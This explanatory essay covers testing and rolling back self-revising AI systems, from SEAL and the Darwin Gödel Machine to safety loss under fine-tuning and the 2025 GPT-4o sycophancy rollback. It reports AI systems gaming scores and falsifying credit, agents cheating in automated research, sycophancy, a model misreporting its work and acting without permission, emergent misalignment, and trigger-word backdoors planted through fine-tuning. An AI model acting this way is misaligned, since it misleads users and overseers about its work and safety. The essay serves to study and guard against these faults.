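Testing two versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, reveal nothing about which is better, so only the others count. If the versions get different results on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of a small difference is about

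√(d/n).

When both versions run the same 200 tasks and get different results on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.2 points. It would be 5 points if each version ran a separate set of 200 tasks, because one version might get an easier set.

For example, suppose the two versions differ on 20 tasks, and the new one wins 15 of them and scores 5 points higher overall. If the change had no effect, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the new version would win 15 or more about 2% of the time. If the versions were tested on separate sets of tasks, luck alone would produce a 5-point lead about 16% of the time. A result of 13 wins to 7 is much less convincing, since 13 or more wins would occur by chance 13% of the time.

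Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the system should have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points and a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change. It then needs about 1,500 shared tasks, compared with about 7,700 for each version if the versions are tested on separate sets.

Now suppose that 10 of the 200 proposed changes really do raise the success rate by 5 points, while the other 190 do nothing. The system accepts any change that beats a threshold that one worthless change in 20 would pass. "Two rounds" means that it retests everything it accepted on 200 new tasks, with the same threshold:

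| Test | Worthless changes accepted | Useful changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a known rate of 50%, one round | 9.5 | 4.1 | 30% |
| The same, two rounds | 0.5 | 1.7 | 78% |
| Paired comparison, one round | 9.5 | 7.3 | 43% |
| The same, two rounds | 0.5 | 5.3 | 92% |

With either method, most of the changes accepted after one round are worthless. The second round removes nearly all of the worthless changes, but without pairing it leaves the system with fewer than two of its ten useful changes. Pairing helps most when a revision alters few answers, as in Cho and colleagues' medical test, where about 7% of the held-out answers changed between right and wrong.

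### Keeping earlier versions

Even a careful test will accept some bad changes, so a system needs a way to return to an earlier version. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed a practical method for this, the success-story algorithm. It periodically checks the system's changes to itself and undoes those that have not been followed by a higher rate of reward, measured from the change to the present. A change that looked good at first can therefore still be undone if it leads to bad changes later. But the algorithm can keep a harmful change if reward rises for another reason, such as customers asking easier questions just after the change.

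A paired comparison with a stored version avoids this because both versions answer the same questions. If the stored version is the original, the comparison can also show small losses that have added up over many changes.

A stored version chosen for its high score also needs a fresh test, because that score may be partly luck. If a system tests 40 equally good versions on 200 separate tasks each and returns to the one with the highest score, that version will appear about 7.6 points better than it is.

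### Faults that a good score can hide

None of these methods can detect damage to an ability that the tests leave out, and they can miss rare faults even in the abilities that the tests cover. If a change causes a serious error in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 200 conversations has only a 2% chance of including one. A perfect score on 200 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%. Tests also can't show how a change will affect revisions that the system has not yet proposed. The Gödel machine's proof was supposed to cover those effects.

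The calculations also assume that the scores have not been falsified. H59 would have passed any test that relied on EURISKO's own record of which heuristic discovered each conjecture, however many conjectures it contained. The tasks, the scoring program and the stored versions must therefore be outside the part of the system that can change.

Protecting the scoring program doesn't help if the program measures the wrong thing. If the refund company scores its assistant by how few customers ask for a human employee, a change that hides this option will do well in every fresh, paired test. The gain is valid by the company's measure, just as EURISKO's ships with 101 crew members were valid under the rules of the game. More test cases would only make the company more confident in the change. To find the fault, someone has to look at what the assistant now does, as Lenat did when he watched H59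 run.

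## Experiments in which AI systems revise themselves or other models

Some experimental systems retrain their own weights, while others leave the model unchanged and rewrite only the code around it. Failed code changes are much easier to undo. A system that saves every version of its code can restore an old one exactly, provided that the same model is still available, and it can often remove one bad edit while keeping the later ones. Restoring old weights discards every later improvement, unless the system kept each update in a separate adapter.

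### SEAL

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce updates for their own weights, a method they call SEAL. Each update starts from a self-edit, which is training data the model writes for itself, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate. For example, if the refund assistant received a memo about the new return rule, its self-edit might state that a customer can't return a laptop after 20 days but can still return a book.

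For learning facts, the method works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. In the inner update, a separate copy of the model trains on the passage and one of the self-edits, using a LoRA adapter.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the training program picks the self-edit whose copy did best and fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits like it. It discards the copies.
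5. The process repeats with new passages.

The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which Zweiger and colleagues chose because GRPO and another common algorithm were unstable. It uses only self-edits from the current model, because a self-edit that helped an earlier version may not help the current one.

They ran two rounds of this, with 50 passages each, on a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Then they tested how well the model could learn from new passages, either one at a time or 200 together:

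| Training data | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's self-edits before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. With single passages, reinforcement learning produced a little over half of SEAL's improvement over that baseline. With 200 passages, it added only 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 questions, and about three-quarters of the improvement came from self-edits the model could already write. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is too small to matter with single passages but more convincing with 200.

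Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could easily understand when they were in its prompt, so finding the right passage and putting it in the prompt would probably score above 47% without any training.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The model chose from a menu of rotations, flips and other variations of the examples instead of writing training text. It also set the learning rate, the number of passes and which tokens to count in the loss. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, a Llama model with one billion weights produced five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. Without an update, the model solved none of the puzzles.

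The best settings known from earlier work scored 100%, because the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with them. Those settings were the same for every puzzle, so SEAL may have learned one good combination of settings without learning to choose settings for each puzzle, and eight puzzles are too few to tell.

Scoring a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a copy of the model. The two rounds of the fact experiment needed 500 trials, or about four to six hours if run one after another. By contrast, in ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a program can often check an attempt by matching text.

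SEAL's reward depends only on how well the model answers questions about the new passage, so it doesn't discourage damage to earlier knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it with a self-edit after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. They didn't measure the effect on unrelated abilities in this test. The researchers suggest lowering the reward when the model gets questions wrong that it used to get right, or limiting updates to directions meant to spare old knowledge, as in AlphaEdit.

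The model contributed only the wording of its training text and, for the puzzles, the choice of settings. People supplied the passages, the questions and answers, the instruction to list implications, and the loop that selected the best versions. Zweiger and colleagues propose that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt, which would let it learn from text that comes without questions. But the model would then influence its own score, as H59 did in EURISKO, and could get a high reward by writing easy questions.

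### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In their main experiment it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model whose weights never change. The first version has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of versions and repeats these steps 80 times:

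1. It chooses a version from the archive as the parent.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising versions go on to another 140.

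The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where s is the share of tasks the version solves and n is the number of its working offspring. A version that solves 50% and already has four offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system chooses it almost three times as often. This keeps weaker versions in play, and the best agent did descend from two versions that had scored below their own parents.

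On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot version had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. Its score was lower on the full benchmark probably in part because picking the highest of many scores favors lucky results. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large for luck to explain.

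Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. They let the agent view part of a file and replace a single passage in it. The agent also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best solution, which improves results partly because it uses more computation on each task.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
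|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. When the original agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when agents revised themselves. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore required only an unchanging agent to make the changes, an archive and a test. The agent's growing skill at revising itself accounts for at most the other 11 points.

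That comparison is uneven because a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code, the agent's most basic skill. The system discarded the rest with little loss, but its test for joining the archive covers no other ability. Zhang and colleagues report total scores, which don't show how many tasks the first agent solved but the best one fails. They did check whether developing a version only on Python tasks narrowed its abilities. That version was slightly better at Python and worse at other languages than one developed on all the languages, but it was still far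 better than the first agent.

The evidence that the improvements are general is mixed. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although its development had not used Polyglot tasks. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the original model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the developed agent 59.5%. But the agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini improved Polyglot scores only from 32.0% to 33.3% when run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6% to 36.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as further evidence of generality, but the gains fit at least as well with the view that the agent's changes worked around weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

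People decided how the archive works, how to choose parents and what to test. They also wrote o1's instructions, which explain how the agent's code is organised and warn against mistakes such as endless loops. On SWE-bench, o1 also received the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no memorised solutions, and the transfer to Polyglot supports this finding. In a separate experiment on claims that models make up, one variant raised its score without fixing the fault.

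### Later self-revising agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the program the system can rewrite. On the coding benchmark Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the original. It also got better at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and at designing rewards for robots.

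The system's changes to its procedure included a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed. The researchers then moved the revised procedure to another field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It still produced better agents there, and almost all of the benefit came from the procedure, not from the task-solving code that moved with it. This is better evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine gave that a system can improve its own way of improving. But people still fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents, and the model's weights stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

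Other successors change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges a version by its branch of descendants. A version may score well and still be a poor starting point for further changes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of each branch could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate that value from test scores. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) develops coding agents through what it calls comparative evolution.

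A better search method doesn't by itself show which abilities an agent has lost. The main results for hyperagents are gains on the chosen kinds of task and transfer to a new field. They don't include a count of old tasks that later versions can no longer do, and judging a version by its descendants' scores doesn't provide one either. Testing every saved version on the same old tasks, as in SEAGym, would reveal the losses. Those tasks would have to include safety tests, because a self-revising agent can become less safe while its coding improves.

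### Automated researchers that repair other models

AI systems can also revise other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain smaller models with known alignment failures. These are behaviours that developers don't want, such as deceiving users, telling them what they want to hear (sycophancy) or obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). The researchers chose ten failures and, for each, an open model that showed it and had two to seven billion weights.

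For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the outcome, and all five agents could see it.

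On each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated what share of the gap between the old score and a perfect one the method had closed, the same measure Asawa and colleagues used for gains from experience. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero unless the method improves the score on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average is 33%.

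For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke the fault and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings did just as well, so the agents' last gains on the benchmarks brought no measurable benefit in the audit.

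Many of the methods are familiar from research on forgetting. About three-quarters used the target model's own outputs, and 63% included a way to preserve old abilities, such as a KL penalty or replay. In a test on sycophancy, the choice of training loss had a large effect. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap. They closed 18.7% with a KL term that trained the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy, and 26.4% with no such limits.

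### Damage from the repairs

Chen and colleagues say the repairs largely preserved general ability, but their check was lenient. They tested exam knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected a model only if the confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could score 10 points lower than the original and still pass.

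Exam knowledge held up in most cases. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and by 5 after the one for social bias. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. That figure is rough because the tests shared the same questions and some shared a model, but damage is still a much better explanation than chance. If developers made several such repairs to one model and compared each version only with the one before, every repair could pass while the model became useless at following instructions.

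Refusing too much is another side effect. In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week repairing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Fixing one failure rarely made another much worse, and about a third of the attempts improved all ten. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the system rejected it because it made the model refuse harmless requests. The best accepted attempt scored 21.6, less than half as much. Even that attempt made the model refuse slightly more than the original, and it passed only because the difference was within the margin of error. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 failed the check on refusals.

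### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for seven of the failures. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on a relevant failure. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

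The agents had large advantages over the human researchers, who submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each score, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Scoring by geometric mean also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because missing one benchmark brings the score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would use the agents' first proposals or let the researchers revise their ideas too.

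The total costs are also closer than the hourly rates, which were about $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher. A team of five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs, while a researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200.

In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in every run had read the same published research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach. The agents mostly chose, combined and adjusted known methods, and did so many more times than a person could in two days.

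### How far the repairs depended on the tests

People chose the failures, wrote the rules and inspected each benchmark by hand before using it. The choice of benchmarks strongly affected whether the repairs also worked on other benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark the team hadn't seen and made the model worse on another.

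The agents also sometimes cheated, which a later review found in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods that the researchers reported involved cheating. But the final reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, so it may have missed cheating that the agents also failed to recognise.

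In the experiment closest to a company's own development work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version of the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it had used the same audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65% is not a held-out result. The audit also can't show whether Sonnet 5's training matches Anthropic's in other respects.

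All of these repairs started from a fault that someone already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They propose training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, so that people can build tests before the new failures appear.

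## Protecting safety behaviour, releasing a revision and undoing it

Chen and colleagues' agents trained known faults out of models, but later training can bring such faults back. A chat model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so an update unrelated to safety can weaken those refusals.

Suppose the refund company fine-tunes its assistant on thousands of helpful replies and no refusals. The network represents a request for help with a complaint letter and one for help with a forged receipt in partly similar ways, so training it to answer the first also makes it somewhat more likely to answer the second.

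This damage is hard to notice in ordinary use. Treat each reply as a choice between refusing and answering, and let z be the difference between the two output scores, so that

probability of refusing = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If a model refuses to forge receipts 99% of the time, its log-odds of refusing, z, are about 4.6. If training lowers z by 4 for every request, the model refuses to forge receipts only 64% of the time. The same shift lowers its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 0.02%, which looks like a small improvement.

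### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this loss in two chat models of the time. They trained each model for one pass on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating:

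| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forgot their safety training, or that training only for helpfulness upset a balance between helpfulness and caution. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. The damage also varied by category. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so an average over all 11 can hide a large decline in one.

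Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate at which it gave the worst kind of answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. Both models are from 2023, so these figures don't predict how much safety behaviour a current model would lose. But they show that refusals aren't guaranteed to survive an update just because the company's own data is clean.

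### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen because they brought out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

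*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant that wrote them.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models accepted such requests much more often than the ones trained on insecure code, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. So a model that has lost a restraint behaves differently from one that has picked up a bad disposition:

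| | Reply to a harmful request | Reply to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Lost restraint | Complies | Normal |
| New bad disposition | May still refuse | Sometimes volunteers harmful advice |

A company that tests only refusals could miss the second fault entirely.

Researchers disagree about the cause. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, linked to morally dubious characters in the pre-training text, that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced misbehaviour and weakening it reduced misbehaviour, which suggests that narrow training had brought out a character the model could already imitate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier alignment training. Erosion probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model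 without such training. In either case, the fault may be easy to reverse, since the OpenAI team largely restored normal behaviour by training on a few hundred good examples.

### Safety losses in agents that revise themselves

Betley and colleagues chose the harmful examples themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents also become less safe when they improve themselves without anyone giving them bad data. They called this "misevolution" and studied whether it arises from changes to the model's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which it carries out steps and combines the results).

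For the first route, they tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model scored lower on safety afterwards. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Some of the models were base models, which had few trained refusals to lose, so a model that had trained itself to operate a computer gives clearer evidence of lost restraint. Before that training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it did neither.

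Memory can do similar damage even when the weights stay fixed. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

In another memory test, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent much like the refund assistant. It remembered its earlier cases and how customers had rated them. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each stage, so the timing is unreliable. But in 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models also often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against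 the interests of the customer or the company. They never did so without the memories. The researchers had written a misleading lesson into the memories, so the cases show that models will follow such a lesson but don't measure how often one arises.

In tests of the third route, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and later reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. When agents considered adopting software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. These results show that the agents were careless, but they can't show a decline because neither test has a score from before the agents began to collect tools.

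An automatic search for a better coding workflow selected one that makes three attempts and chooses among them, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step may explain the drop. If the three attempts were independent and the step always preferred code to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a step that picks the most complete answer will tend to discard refusals, even if it looks harmless.

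Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies:

| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers | Higher than with the remedy | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools from the internet | Refusals of malicious software | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

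The remedy for the weights was a short round of safety training. Each of the other remedies was a single instruction, such as to treat memories as references rather than rules. The instruction to check outside software helped most, but agents still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

### Protective methods and their costs

The most obvious way to protect safety behaviour is replay, which here means mixing refusals into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time after training, instead of 31.8%. This prevented a little under half of the increase caused by training. Adding more examples didn't help, as the rate with 1,000 was 22.1%. The examples came from another project's dataset. The model's own earlier refusals might work better, as models' own answers did when Shi and colleagues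 tested other abilities.

Too many refusals in the data can make a model refuse harmless requests. That was the main reason attempts failed in Chen and colleagues' week-long repair run. The refund company should therefore include requests that sound suspicious but deserve an answer, such as a customer asking how the shop detects forged receipts.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to steer a model during training, called preventative steering. They find a direction that represents an unwanted trait by taking the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. They add this direction to the model's activity during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

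Deliberately adding the trait during training can reduce how much of it the model learns. Suppose the training data would pull the model's activity along the bad direction from 0 to 3. If steering supplies 2 of these units, the weights only learn to produce the remaining 1, so the model ends at 1 instead of 3 once the steering is removed. If steering supplies all 3, training no longer pushes the weights in that direction.

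In the Anthropic tests, preventative steering limited the unwanted traits and largely preserved general ability. Subtracting the direction from a finished model also suppressed the traits, but it lowered scores on general knowledge. The main drawback of preventative steering is that developers must know which trait to guard against and have a direction that represents it, so it would not have helped with a fault that nobody had thought of.

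A KL penalty towards the old model doesn't require such knowledge, but it also resists the changes you want. David Kaczér and colleagues compared these approaches in 2025 as defences against emergent misalignment. Mixing in general instruction data worked best overall when the data was chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model scored it. For an ordinary update, mixing in well-chosen data is the sensible first step because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

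### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a bad revision can pass its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

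Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. As a made-up example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change makes feedback 20% of the total, the honest answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises that to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

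The model went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes topics, with no release test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the new reward used. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a trial too. The expert testers gave the only independent warning, but they had no score to compare with the other results.

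The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

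Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let faults in behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also trains on user feedback but releases new versions far more often. In September 2025 it described the training of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

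0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. By Cursor's own figures, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2026, the company said that it could release new versions of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours.

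Short cycles keep the training data close to what the current model does. An accepted edit is also a more specific signal than a thumbs-up for a conversation about someone's life. But users can accept code that later turns out to be wrong. Cursor also reported that its Composer model learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the training discarded those attempts instead of penalising them.

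Frequent releases also make it harder to undo a faulty one. If a fault takes a week to appear and the company releases a version every five hours, about 34 versions will have followed the faulty one. Cursor's approach therefore suits faults that show up within hours, but the refund company's faults may take weeks. A customer who receives wrong advice may not complain until the refund fails to arrive.

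### A release procedure

For the refund assistant, a reasonable procedure has five parts:

1. **Fixed tests.** Run the old version, the original version and the candidate on the same items, with the memory, tools and instructions that customers will meet. Include harmful requests by category, harmless requests that sound suspicious, and ordinary questions that might reveal a bad disposition. Add every past incident to the set.
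2. **A limited rollout.** Give the candidate to a small, random share of customers, and decide beforehand which results would end the trial.
3. **Monitoring.** Check refunds granted, complaints and a sample of whole conversations. At least one measure should be independent of anything the training rewarded.
4. **A saved earlier version.** Keep the weights together with the instructions, code, tools and memory that belonged to them, and practise restoring all of it.
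5. **A named person who can stop the release.** This person needs the authority to act on a doubt that no test has confirmed, and should not lose anything by a delay.

Before OpenAI redeployed a long-running agent inside the company, it replayed past incidents in which the agent had overstepped its limits, this time with a monitor that could pause a session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

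Fixed tests can miss harmful behaviour that is triggered by particular words. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of their test instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added three trigger words to the same instructions, the rate rose to 63.3%. A company that accepts training data from outside must therefore inspect the data as well as the finished model.

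A limited rollout can also miss rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, a company needs about 30,000 conversations. If the refund assistant handles 20,000 a day and 5% of them go to the candidate, the trial would have to last 30 days, and someone would still have to recognise the fault. Rare but serious faults therefore need tests designed to provoke them.

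OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows the procedure working before release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in that it was less honest about what it had and had not done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. This would restart training from an earlier saved version, discarding the faulty training but keeping the pre-training.

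### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old weights stops the faulty version from doing more harm, but it doesn't undo what that version has already done. The refund company can't easily recover money it has paid out, and a customer may already have acted on bad advice. An agent with access to other systems may have sent emails, deleted files or leaked data. If the developer has published the faulty weights, other people will still have copies.

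The faulty version may also have left material that affects its replacement. If it recorded in its notes that generous refunds please customers, the restored model will read those notes. The company must therefore find and remove any memories, tools and code created since the release. It should also leave customer ratings from that period out of training, or at least check them first.

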